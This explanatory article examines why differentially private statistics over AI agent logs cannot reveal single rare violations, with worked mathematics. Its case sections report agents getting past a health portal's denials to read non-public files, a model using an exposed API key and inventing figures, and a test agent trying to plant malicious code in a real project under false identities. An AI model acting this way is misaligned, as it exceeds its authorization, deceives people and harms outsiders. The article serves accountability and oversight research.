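# Differential privacy and the detection of rare violations by AI agents

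## What agent logs contain and what differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that someone reading published statistics about a collection of records cannot tell with much confidence whether any one record was included. Whoever computes the statistics meets this guarantee by adding a measured amount of random noise. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the definition in 2006. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census, and several large technology companies use it on customer data.

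AI agents are AI systems that take actions through software tools, such as sending a payment or editing a file, with little step-by-step human direction. The firms that run them keep records of what the agents did. These records are the obvious source for an outside reviewer who has to judge the agents' conduct, but they also contain a lot of other people's private information. Differentially private statistics might inform the reviewer while protecting those people. However, the noise added to these statistics is meant to hide single records, and the reviewer may be looking for a single event.

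### What an agent log records

An agent receives an instruction and then works in a loop. A language model picks an action, a software tool carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. The agent log stores the instructions, the tool calls, the results and the times.

A user might ask an agent that pays invoices to pay a plumber, but only the part of the bill they agreed on. The agent searches the user's mail for the agreement, reads the invoice, looks up the account balance, and calls the payment tool with an account number and an amount. This is a session, meaning one continuous piece of agent work for one user. The session's record contains some of the user's mail, the plumber's bank details, and the account balance.

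*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents built on language models, lists the channels through which sensitive data can leak: the queries an agent writes, the rows it gets back, the arguments it passes to tools, its messages to other agents, its memory and its final answer. The survey contains little about how firms store logs, but a log that keeps every step keeps a copy of whatever went through those channels. Agents often hold broader permissions than the task needs and retrieve more than they return, so the log can contain material that the user never saw. Data that an agent writes to memory in one user's session can also surface in another user's session, which puts the first user's data in the second user's record.

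So the secrets in a log belong to several parties, most obviously the user. Third parties such as the plumber had no dealings with the agent and probably don't know that the log exists. The customer firm, which is the business that deployed the agents, also has secrets, such as supplier prices, credit limits, and perhaps the fraud rules it wrote into the agents' instructions. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that even the names of tables and columns in its database reveal what an organization records about people.

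### Why a log holder would offer statistics

The log holder keeps the raw logs and answers questions about them. The auditor must judge the agents' conduct and sees only what the log holder releases. If the log holder releases raw records, it discloses everyone's private information along with the evidence.

The older remedy is to remove names and account numbers first, but it has a poor record. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) describes the best-known failure, in which Latanya Sweeney used gender, zip code and birth date from public voter rolls in 1997 to find the Massachusetts governor's medical records in a database without names. She found that those three facts uniquely identify 87% of the US population. An agent session contains free text and exact times and amounts, which provide many more ways to identify someone.

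Exact totals are safer than records, but they can still reveal information about individuals. Suppose the log holder reports how many sessions involved a payment to a clinic, once for all users and once for all users except Ms. Ruiz. Each total seems harmless alone, but subtracting the second from the first gives the exact number of Ms. Ruiz's sessions that involved such a payment. Adding noise to both totals makes the difference approximate.

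The guidelines by Near and Darais were a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST published the final version, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), under the same title in March 2025 as Special Publication 800-226. According to NIST, the revisions made the language more precise. The guidelines are meant to help organizations evaluate vendors' claims of differential privacy. Neither the guidelines nor the underlying mathematics deals specifically with agent logs. Applying them to logs is an argument by analogy, in which a session takes the place of a person's record.

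### A running example

Suppose a payments firm runs agents for its customers, with one million sessions a month. In one session this September, an agent sends a transfer that nobody authorized. This is a violation, meaning an action that breaks a stated rule and that a reader can recognize from the session's record. The base rate, the share of sessions that contain a violation, is one in a million. The firm is the log holder, and an outside auditor wants to know how its agents behave. The figures are round to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

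### The definition

Start with two versions of the September log. They are identical except that one of them lacks a single session. Two datasets that differ in this way are neighboring datasets. Call them D and D′, and call M the randomized procedure that turns a log into a published answer. M is differentially private with parameters epsilon (ε) and delta (δ) if, for every neighboring pair and every set S of possible answers,

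Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and if the same holds with D and D′ swapped.

When delta is zero, epsilon caps the ratio between the two probabilities. The cap is 1.11 at epsilon 0.1, 2.72 at epsilon 1, and about 22,000 at epsilon 10. For example, a user may worry that the published figures will lead her bank to turn her down. If the chance of this is 1% without her session in the log, then at epsilon 1 it is at most 2.72% with her session included.

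Steinke (2026), in *One-Sided Differential Privacy*, reads the definition this way, as a limit on how much more likely a bad event becomes than in an ideal world without your data. He adds that the limit rules nothing out when the event was likely anyway. If the bank would have refused her with probability 50% regardless, the limit is 2.72 times 50%, which is more than 100%. The swapped inequality helps here because it keeps the chance that the bank accepts her from falling below 50% divided by 2.72, or 18.4%, so the chance of a refusal rises to 81.6% at most.

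Near and Darais report a consensus that an epsilon of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many real deployments have used values between 1 and 20, and experiments near the top of that range have not always found the protection meaningful. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, argues that people make too much of the exact number, because the hard part is estimating a privacy risk in its context, which any rigorous alternative to differential privacy would also have to do. The running example uses an epsilon of 1.

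Delta is the small extra probability by which a procedure may exceed the cap. Near and Darais note that a procedure that publishes one of n records in full, chosen at random, satisfies the definition as soon as delta is above 1/n. For the payments firm, 1/n is one in a million. They also mention 10⁻⁵ as a common choice of delta when people convert other versions of the guarantee into this one. That value is usually reasonable for conversion because those versions don't allow a total failure. Without such a conversion, a delta of 10⁻⁵ on a log of a million sessions would permit the firm to publish ten complete sessions, chosen at random, every month. A firm with a log this large needs a delta far below one in a million, or zero.

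The guarantee also depends on which datasets count as neighbors. Here, neighbors differ by the addition or removal of one session, which NIST calls *unbounded differential privacy*. Other work keeps the size of the dataset fixed and changes the content of one record, which NIST calls *bounded differential privacy*. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) uses this convention. With a fixed size, the log holder may publish the exact number of sessions, whereas under the add-or-remove convention even that number needs noise. Desfontaines's thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, converts between the two by treating a change as a removal followed by an addition. Each step changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so the two together change it by at most e^(2ε). A procedure with epsilon 1 for the presence of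 a session therefore has epsilon at most 2 for its content, which raises the maximum factor from about 2.7 to about 7.4. For a simple count, epsilon is no higher for content than for presence, because rewriting one session changes the count by at most one.

### One noisy count, worked through

The amount of noise depends on the question's sensitivity, which is the most that one session can change the exact answer. For "how many sessions included a payment?" the sensitivity is 1. For "how much money did the agents send?" it is the largest amount a session can send, so the firm would first have to cap each session's contribution. With a cap of $5,000, the sensitivity would be 5,000.

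The standard way to publish a single number with differential privacy is to add Laplace noise to it. The noise's density peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, and its scale is the sensitivity divided by epsilon. For a count, the density at a distance x from the true value is (ε/2)·e^(−ε|x|). Adding or removing a session changes the true value by at most 1, so its distance from any given published number also changes by at most 1, and the density at that number changes by a factor of at most e^ε. The method therefore satisfies differential privacy with delta equal to zero.

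Suppose 412,306 of the September sessions included a payment. The firm draws noise of −1.3 and publishes 412,304.7. A reader wonders whether a particular payment session is in the log. If it is, the true count is 412,306 and the published figure lies 1.3 away, where the density is 0.136. If it isn't, the true count is 412,305 and the figure lies 0.3 away, where the density is 0.370. The second density is 2.72 times the first, the most that epsilon 1 allows. A reader who knew every other session and started at even odds would now put the chance that the session is missing at 73%, which is the largest shift one such answer can cause.

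How far is a published count likely to be from the truth? The chance that the noise exceeds a distance t in either direction is e^(−εt):

| Distance from the true count | Chance of a larger error at epsilon 1 | Chance of a larger error at epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 3 | 5% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 37% |
| 30 | practically zero | 5% |

At epsilon 1, the published count lies within 3 of the true count 95% of the time. As Near and Darais put it, the noise is the same whether the count is 20 or 20 million. An error of 3 is less than a thousandth of a percent of a count of 412,306, but 15% of a count of 20.

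Noisy counts have decimals, and small ones can come out negative. The firm may round them or replace negative numbers with zeros without any loss of privacy, but replacing negatives with zeros biases the counts upward. If the true count is zero and epsilon is 1, the noise averages zero, but the published figure averages 0.5. The total of many such counts therefore tends to be too high.

### Repeated questions and later use

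Auditors ask more than one question, and the privacy losses add up. Near and Darais give the example of ten analyses of one dataset, each with ε = 0.1, for a total ε of 1. Sarwate and colleagues state the general rule, called basic composition: k answers, each with parameters ε and δ, together satisfy the definition with parameters kε and kδ. This holds even if the auditor chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. The total privacy loss that a log holder is willing to allow is its privacy budget.

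Composition accounts for the privacy lost when someone asks the same question a hundred times and averages away the noise. At epsilon 1 per answer, the average would usually lie within a few tenths of the truth, but the total epsilon would be 100, which offers no meaningful protection. If the firm instead holds the total at 1 and divides it evenly, each answer gets epsilon 0.01, and the noise on a single count stays within 300 in either direction 95% of the time. Basic composition gives only an upper bound on the total privacy loss, and more careful accounting gives a tighter bound when there are many questions. A log holder that answers questions as they arrive must still guess how many will come, and must refuse further questions once the privacy budget is gone.

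Epsilon does not add up across questions about separate groups of sessions. Each session falls in exactly one month, so the firm can publish a noisy count for each month at epsilon 1, and the total epsilon for any session is still 1. For tables like this, Near and Darais say the log holder must fix the list of categories beforehand and report every one, including those with a true count of zero, because a category that appears only when someone falls into it reveals that person's presence.

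Under the post-processing rule, nothing anyone does with a released answer can weaken the guarantee, provided they don't go back to the raw log. The cap of e^ε holds even if a reader combines the answer with voter rolls or leaked data, or analyzes it with software that nobody has written yet. Cyffers counts this among the main reasons to prefer differential privacy to methods that only measure resistance to known attacks.

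If the firm publishes noisy counts and also releases other data from the same log, such as one complete session sent to the auditor, the guarantee still holds for the counts but does not cover the other data. The guarantee also does not prevent inferences that could be made without the person's data. If the counts show that the firm's agents open the full account history in nearly every session, a reader can conclude that they probably opened Ms. Ruiz's, and could conclude the same if her session were missing. Near and Darais describe a differential privacy claim as a pyramid in which each layer depends on those below it. From top to bottom, the layers are epsilon, the privacy unit, correct algorithms, security and access control, assumptions about whom to trust, and the decision to collect the data. The noise in the published counts therefore protects nobody if security fails and a thief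 copies the raw log.

### The privacy unit

In the running example, the guarantee covers one session, but it could cover a smaller or larger unit. Near and Darais consider this choice of privacy unit in many ways more important than epsilon. The smallest common unit is a single event, such as one transaction or one row of a table, and NIST calls protection at this level *event-level privacy*. In an agent log, an event might be one tool call. Units larger than a session include the user, which covers all of that person's sessions, and the customer firm, which covers all the sessions of all its users.

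Near and Darais give the example of a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. A guarantee for single purchases hides whether the total was 632 or 633, but not whether this customer bought fewer than 30 lattes or more than 200, because datasets that differ by that many purchases are not neighbors. Similarly, a guarantee for single sessions is weaker for a user with many sessions. At epsilon 1 per session, a user with 12 sessions in September has a total epsilon of 12, so those sessions together can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^12, or about 163,000.

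To protect whole users, the firm can limit how many sessions per user enter the statistics and scale up the noise to match. With a limit of 50 sessions, one user can change a count by 50, so at epsilon 1 the noisy count is within 150 of the true count 95% of the time, compared with within 3 before. If a customer firm contributes up to 40,000 sessions and the guarantee must cover that customer, the margin grows to 120,000, on a log of one million sessions. Privacy losses also add up again across monthly counts, because a user who comes back every month appears in every count, unless the firm limits the user's sessions over the whole period.

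Free text makes the unit of privacy hard to define. Near and Darais note that if one person writes an email about another and somebody publishes it, it is unclear whose privacy has suffered. Agent sessions are largely text of this kind, so a guarantee for sessions is exact for each session as a unit of data but much looser for the people mentioned in it. A plumber may appear in the sessions of 200 households, none of them his own, and a guarantee for one session or one user then gives him only a two-hundredth of the protection it appears to give. Agent memory causes a similar problem, because removing a session from the log does not remove what later sessions copied from it.

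### Who adds the noise

Everything so far assumes the central model, in which the log holder has the raw log, computes the exact answer and adds noise once, at the end. In the local model, each record gets its noise before anyone collects it, so the collector never holds the true records. Google's RAPPOR system and Apple's data collection have used the local model.

Randomized response, a survey technique from 1965, shows how the local model works and how it reduces accuracy. The respondent flips a coin before answering an awkward yes-or-no question. On heads, they tell the truth; on tails, they flip again and give the answer determined by the second flip. A "yes" may come from the coin, so it can't be held against the person who gave it. The answer is true three times in four and false once in four, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 3 and epsilon is the natural logarithm of 3, about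 1.1.

If this method is applied to one yes-or-no fact in each of the million sessions, the collector will receive about 250,000 "yes" reports even if the true answer is "no" everywhere. Subtracting that expected number and doubling the remainder gives an estimate that is correct on average but has a standard deviation of 866 sessions. A trusted log holder with the same epsilon would add a single draw of noise with a standard deviation of 1.3. Apple used the local model to estimate the popularity of emojis, and Near and Darais note that the results were useful only for the most popular ones.

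The central model suits agent logs because the firm that runs the agents generally already has the raw records, and the noise is there to protect people from the auditor. The firm is "trusted" in this model only in the sense that users rely on it to keep the raw log safe. The auditor also relies on the firm to count honestly, which differential privacy does not ensure. A firm can secretly delete an embarrassing session, count the rest, and publish a figure that fully satisfies the definition of differential privacy.

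## Why accountability often depends on a single event

Even if the payments firm counts honestly, a count answers only some of the questions an auditor may have about its agents. There are five to keep apart:

| Question | In the running example | Does an exact total answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| How often does this kind of violation occur? | How many September sessions contained an unauthorized transfer? | Yes |
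| Did any occur? | Was there at least one? | Yes |
| Which session was it? | Which of the million sessions, and for which user? | No |
| Who is responsible? | Who caused the transfer, and who should have stopped it? | No |
| What evidence supports that? | What did the agent receive, do and get back, and in what order? | No |

An error of one session hardly affects the answer to the first question but can reverse the answer to the second. To answer the last three, the auditor needs the record itself or an extract they have reason to trust. The September total doesn't show whether responsibility lies with the payments firm, the customer firm that wrote the agent's instructions, or an outsider who hid a false instruction in an invoice, because the total is one in each case.

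A log holder that can count violations can usually also point to them. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) presents a monitor that checks every step of an agent's work against rules taken from European data protection law. When a step breaks a rule, the monitor reports the step's position in the session and the kinds of data involved. In the paper's example, a shopping agent sends a marketing email to a customer who never agreed to receive any. The customer had claimed in the chat to have consented the day before, but the monitor accepts only an entry from the shop's own consent system. The evidence is therefore the email and the lack of an earlier consent entry in the record, and consent given later does not undo the violation.

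Such checks make mistakes, so somebody has to read a flagged record before blaming anyone for it. When Kahani and colleagues deliberately introduced a 10% error rate into the data labels, the monitor let up to 12% of attacks through and raised false alarms at a rate of up to 16%. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025), which presents a tool that compares what agents do with their stated privacy policies, also defines compliance for a single execution of a task, so a session that breaks the policy is a violation no matter how many others comply.

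### The Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, where it got past the restrictions and read non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

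The damage seems to have been small. In the same outlet's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that a review had found no sign of access to patient records. Australian ministers called the impact minor. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both the unauthorized access and its handling of the response.

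The Australian government learned of the breach from OpenAI, which found it in a review it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, in July. The review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, and by August 12 the company's security team had written up the Medicare case. On September 10, OpenAI emailed a public inbox of Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff there saw the email the next day, confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing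 that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

A count of unauthorized accesses published in July would presumably have omitted this one, because OpenAI had not yet found it. A later, complete count would have included it, but Services Australia could have done little with the number. The agency needed to know that the portal was its own, what the flaw was and what the agent had read. OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents. Those incidents are a tiny share of billions of runs, but each organization still needed a notice about its own case.

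Besides the evidence from OpenAI, Services Australia had its own logs, which it checked to see whether the agent had done more than the email described. An outside auditor of the payments firm may have no such second record unless a bank or the recipient of the transfer can supply one.

Finding the event did not settle who was responsible for it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The facts relevant to responsibility are specific to that run. OpenAI was operating the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and the portal had repeatedly denied the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the denials.

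OpenAI disclosed a smaller case of the same kind in September. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, a model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county found an exposed API key, a code that gives software access to a service. The model used the key without authorization, failed to get the figures and made some up. The key's owner would want to know about that one use, as would the person who received the invented figures.

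### The UK test runs

In the second case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times between July 25 and 28, 2026, with agents built on seven models. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated company network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

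In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The agent used false identities to vouch for its own work. A bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, and the project's maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

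AISI learned of this from a security alert about an unusual network connection by one test machine, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI contained the incident within about an hour and later scanned around 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behavior. That single connection triggered the alert before AISI had compiled any totals.

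Anthropic's later publication, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), a figure missing from the first reports. Across all the models, the share was 10 in 122 (8%). Violations were not rare in this test, but it ran with open internet access and no safeguards. Its figures are therefore weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, and they cannot support a base rate like the running example's one in a million.

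A record can add information even when the totals are already known, as this case shows. In one passage of its written reasoning, the agent judged it more likely that the website it was using was real, yet it seems to have treated the two developers it targeted as part of the exercise. What Anthropic should fix depends heavily on whether the agent mistook strangers for legitimate targets or knowingly attacked outsiders, but the total of 17 is the same either way. Anthropic therefore built its assessment around one transcript, which it examined in depth before going through the other eight.

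### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires record-keeping before anything goes wrong. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime so that people can trace situations where the system may present a risk. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this period. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to document the Medicare breach, so if it had deleted its logs after 30 days, the record of the run would already have been gone.

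None of these logging duties applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. An agent that only pays invoices is probably not high-risk, so these articles might never apply to the payments firm.

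Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred as soon as it establishes a causal link to its system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, with shorter limits for the most serious cases. The provider must then investigate. Because the duty covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before the postponed rules apply.

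Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. They must track and document serious incidents and report the relevant information and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied to newly released models since August 2025.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report must give the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally at the time.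 The law defines these incidents narrowly, and the Medicare breach would probably not qualify because nobody was hurt.

All of these reporting duties concern an identified event. A monthly total does not give a firm the date, country or cause of an incident, and a 15-day deadline has to run from the discovery of a particular one. A statistic might prompt the firm to look for an incident, but the firm could not complete the report from it alone.

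Australia may soon introduce its own reporting duty. In November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review prompted by the Medicare breach. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the recommendations include having officials consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behavior and cyber incidents by agents, but the review creates no duty and sets no start date. The government has said that national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, will require notification of incidents. It is still unclear how quickly companies will have to report.

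### When the question is about rates

A single dramatic event can also distract from a more useful finding. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which covers the July attack, reports that OpenAI's agents behaved worse when they had a task that might be impossible and a great deal of time and computing effort to spend on it. The record of one run could show an agent misbehaving on an impossible task, but showing that the task was part of the reason requires comparing many runs with and without such tasks. If the pattern holds, changing how OpenAI sets tasks would prevent more harm than tracing the faults of any one agent.

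AISI is adding live monitoring and finer network controls to its tests, and it can find out whether they work by comparing the rate at which agents overstep before and after the change. A regulator deciding which firms to inspect first also needs rates, and it can get them without reading anyone's private communications.

Comparisons between providers also need rates, because raw counts can easily mislead. In the AISI case, Anthropic's model took 17 of the actions and another model took two. The Hacker News points out that AISI did not present this split as a comparison, and that its report does not establish that the two models faced matching conditions. Anthropic's later figure for its model's runs supplies one of the missing denominators. Subtracting those runs from the total leaves 79 runs of the other six models. Only one of those 79 runs contained unsanctioned actions, a rate of about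 1%, compared with 21% for Anthropic's model. The gap is large, but the runs' conditions may have differed.

The count also depends on the unit. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the 19 actions all belonged to "a few connected behaviors" and that one Mythos 5 agent was behind most of them. The same events can therefore be counted as 19 actions, 10 runs or a few behaviors, so an auditor comparing two firms needs both to use the same unit.

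The noise added by differential privacy often does little harm when answering questions like these. At an epsilon of 1 per run, a noisy count of the 10 runs would have fallen between 7 and 13 about 95% of the time, which is accurate enough to show that the problem was common in that test. California's law covers both kinds of question. The Office of Emergency Services receives a report on each incident, and from 2027 it must also publish a yearly summary of anonymous, aggregated information.

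## Why a differentially private answer cannot reveal one violation

An exact total for September would show whether any agent had sent an unauthorized transfer. Once the payments firm protects that total with differential privacy, the auditor can no longer rely on it to reveal a single unauthorized transfer. A better way of adding noise would not help, because the limit follows from the definition of differential privacy.

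### A yes-or-no question that turns on one session

*How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies* (Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya, 2019) proves the limit for any yes-or-no question. Its motivating examples are bank fraud, malignant tumors and counterterrorism, where an analyst labels a record as anomalous because it differs from the others. But the proof uses nothing specific to anomalies, so it also covers an unauthorized transfer that a reader can recognize from the session alone.

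Take the September log with the violating session and a clean log that lacks only that session. The question is "Did any violation occur?" Let a be the probability of a wrong "yes" on the clean log, and b the probability of a wrong "no" on the log with the violation. A "yes" then has probability a on the clean log and 1 − b on the other. The two logs are neighbors, so with delta at zero

1 − b ≤ e^ε · a

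If both errors were smaller than 1/(1 + e^ε), the left side would be larger than e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the right side would be smaller than it, which is impossible. At least one error must therefore be 1/(1 + e^ε) or more.

At epsilon 0.1 this minimum is 0.475, barely better than the 0.5 of a coin toss. It is 0.269 at epsilon 1 and 0.0067 at epsilon 5. The firm can reach the minimum by reporting the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. At epsilon 1 the auditor would then get the right answer 73% of the time, and in a year without violations about three of the twelve monthly answers would be "yes."

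The result applies to the two logs jointly. A firm that always answers "no" satisfies any privacy guarantee and is never wrong about a clean log, but it misses every violation. Between this extreme and always answering "yes", reducing one error increases the other. At epsilon 1, a firm that wrongly answers "yes" about a clean log at most 1% of the time will miss the violation at least 97.3% of the time.

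Asif and colleagues conclude that differential privacy is inherently incapable of identifying anomalies both accurately and privately, and they propose a different privacy definition for that purpose. "Incapable" is too strong if any epsilon is allowed, since an error of 0.0067 would satisfy many auditors. They prove that accuracy about one record requires a large epsilon, so their conclusion depends on what a large epsilon still protects.

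### Detection and false alarms

An auditor usually receives more than a "yes" or "no." The firm might publish a table of noisy counts, and the auditor would then decide whether the table justifies an alarm. Sarwate and colleagues treat differential privacy as a limit on all such decisions. Whatever rule the auditor follows, the rates of false alarms and missed violations must satisfy both

false alarm rate + e^ε · miss rate ≥ 1 − δ

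e^ε · false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − δ

Here the false alarm rate is the chance of an alarm when the violating session is absent. The detection rate is one minus the miss rate, so the lower inequality can be rewritten as

detection rate ≤ e^ε · false alarm rate + δ

Suppose the auditor accepts a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. At epsilon 1, ignoring delta, the auditor can then detect at most about 0.027% of violations, or roughly 1 in 3,700. An auditor who ignored the published table and raised alarms at random at the same rate would detect 0.01%, so the table can improve detection by a factor of at most about 2.7.

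An auditor who gives only one verdict a month could tolerate more false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the maximum detection rate rises to 13.6%. The other inequality implies that catching 90% of violations at epsilon 1 requires a false alarm rate of at least 73%.

If delta is as small as a log of a million sessions requires, it adds almost nothing to the maximum detection rate. If the auditor allows no false alarms, the detection rate cannot exceed delta.

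### The odds that a violation is present

The same limit applies to how much an output can reasonably change an auditor's belief. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the log contains the violating session, given an output, equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of that output's probability with the session to its probability without it. When delta is zero, differential privacy caps this ratio at e^ε.

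de Fondeville (2026), in *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off*, uses this form to explain epsilon to people who are not statisticians, such as data protection officials. He considers an attacker who wants to know whether a particular person's record is in a dataset, and shows that a published result can multiply the attacker's belief by at most e^ε. The auditor is in the same position as this attacker. Both want to learn from the output whether one particular record is there, and the mathematics doesn't distinguish between their motives.

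Suppose the auditor estimates from the base rate that a particular unauthorized transfer has a one-in-a-million chance of being in the log. At an epsilon of 1, no output can raise that chance above about 2.7 in a million. Raising it to 50% would require e^ε to be about a million, or an epsilon of about 13.8. Raising it to 95% would require an epsilon of about 16.8.

These figures agree with the detection rates. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 and a detection rate of 0.027%, an alarm about such a transfer has a 2.7 in a million chance of being correct.

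The cap on belief requires delta to be zero, which excludes Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, a common alternative to Laplace noise. De Fondeville shows that with Gaussian noise, an extreme output can raise the attacker's belief arbitrarily close to certainty. This helps the auditor very little, because such outputs are rare. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 on a count and a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the detection rate is about 0.33%. That is 33 times better than chance, but the auditor still misses more than 99% of violations.

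### When the session exists but its content is in question

The comparisons so far are between a log with the violating session and a log without it. But the auditor may already know that the session took place, perhaps because the user has a receipt, and only want to know whether the agent broke a rule in it. The two logs to compare then contain the same number of sessions but differ in the content of one.

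Under the add-or-remove convention, a change of content counts as two steps. Asif and colleagues give the factor over d steps as e^(εd), which is 7.4 for two steps at epsilon 1. The maximum detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore rises from 0.027% to 0.074%, and reaching even odds from a base rate of one in a million requires an epsilon of about 6.9 instead of 13.8.

The larger factor reflects how steps are counted more than a real gain. Under the fixed-size convention, a change of content counts as one step, so the factor is again e^ε. An auditor comparing epsilons from two firms should therefore check which convention each uses. A simple count of violations doesn't benefit from the larger factor under either convention.

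The limit is strictest for a list of flagged sessions. Suppose the firm publishes the session numbers its detector has flagged, and only sessions in the log can appear on the list. A session missing from the log then has zero probability of appearing. Under differential privacy, if the same session is in the log, it can appear with probability at most e^ε × 0 + δ = δ. An accurate list of flags therefore cannot be differentially private at any ε unless δ is large.

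The firm could get around this by fixing the range of session numbers in advance and flagging some numbers at random. At epsilon 1, if the firm flagged 1% of innocent sessions, the list would contain about 10,000 of them. The chance that the list also included the session with the unauthorized transfer would be at most 7.4%.

### Why a better detector does not help

These derivations use only the probabilities of the published outputs, so they hold however the firm or the auditor analyzes the data. Even if the firm's detector is perfect and finds the unauthorized transfer every time, the noise added before publication hides that finding from the auditor by making each possible output nearly as likely as it would have been without that session.

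The auditor cannot recover it afterwards either, because the post-processing rule covers every later analysis, however much computing power it uses. The bounds already assume De Fondeville's attacker, who knows every record except one and uses the most powerful statistical test for the two hypotheses, so a real auditor will usually do worse.

Evidence from elsewhere can help the auditor by changing the starting odds. If a bank's complaint raises the chance of a particular transfer 10,000-fold, from one in a million to one in a hundred, an output at epsilon 1 can then raise it by at most a factor of 2.7, to 2.7%.

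There are four ways to escape the limit, and each changes one of its assumptions:

- **More violations.** Asif and colleagues show that the trade-off between the two errors relaxes when the datasets differ in more than one record. With 14 violating sessions and an epsilon of 1, the factor between "all 14" and "none" is already above one million.
- **A weaker guarantee.** The firm can raise epsilon, or it can exempt some sessions from protection.
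- **A different protected unit.** If the guarantee covers single tool calls and the agent made 40 unauthorized calls in one session, removing the session removes 40 units, so the factor is e^40. The session as a whole then has almost no protection.
- **An output that stays with someone who already holds the record.** The guarantee limits what other people can learn from what the firm releases. The firm can run an exact detector on its own log and read the flagged session, as OpenAI did when it found the Medicare breach in its own records.

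The choice of unit can also make violations harder for the auditor to detect. Suppose one customer firm wrote bad instructions that caused 500 unauthorized transfers in September. If the guarantee covers whole customer firms, removing that customer removes all 500 violations, yet the probability of any answer still changes by a factor of at most e^ε. More violations help the auditor only if they are spread over many protected units.

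### Does a large epsilon solve the problem?

Raising epsilon solves this problem for the auditor. At epsilon 10, the minimum error from the yes-or-no argument falls to 0.000045. A noisy count of violations is then within half a unit of the truth 99.3% of the time, so rounding it usually gives the exact number. Real deployments have used epsilons this large.

But the cap applies to every fact in the log, and most private facts are much more common than the violation. The table shows the highest probability that someone who has seen an output could reasonably assign to a particular session being in the log, when delta is zero.

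| Chance beforehand | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 5 | Epsilon 10 | Epsilon 13.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% | 50% |
| One in 1,000 | 0.27% | 13% | 96% | 99.9% |
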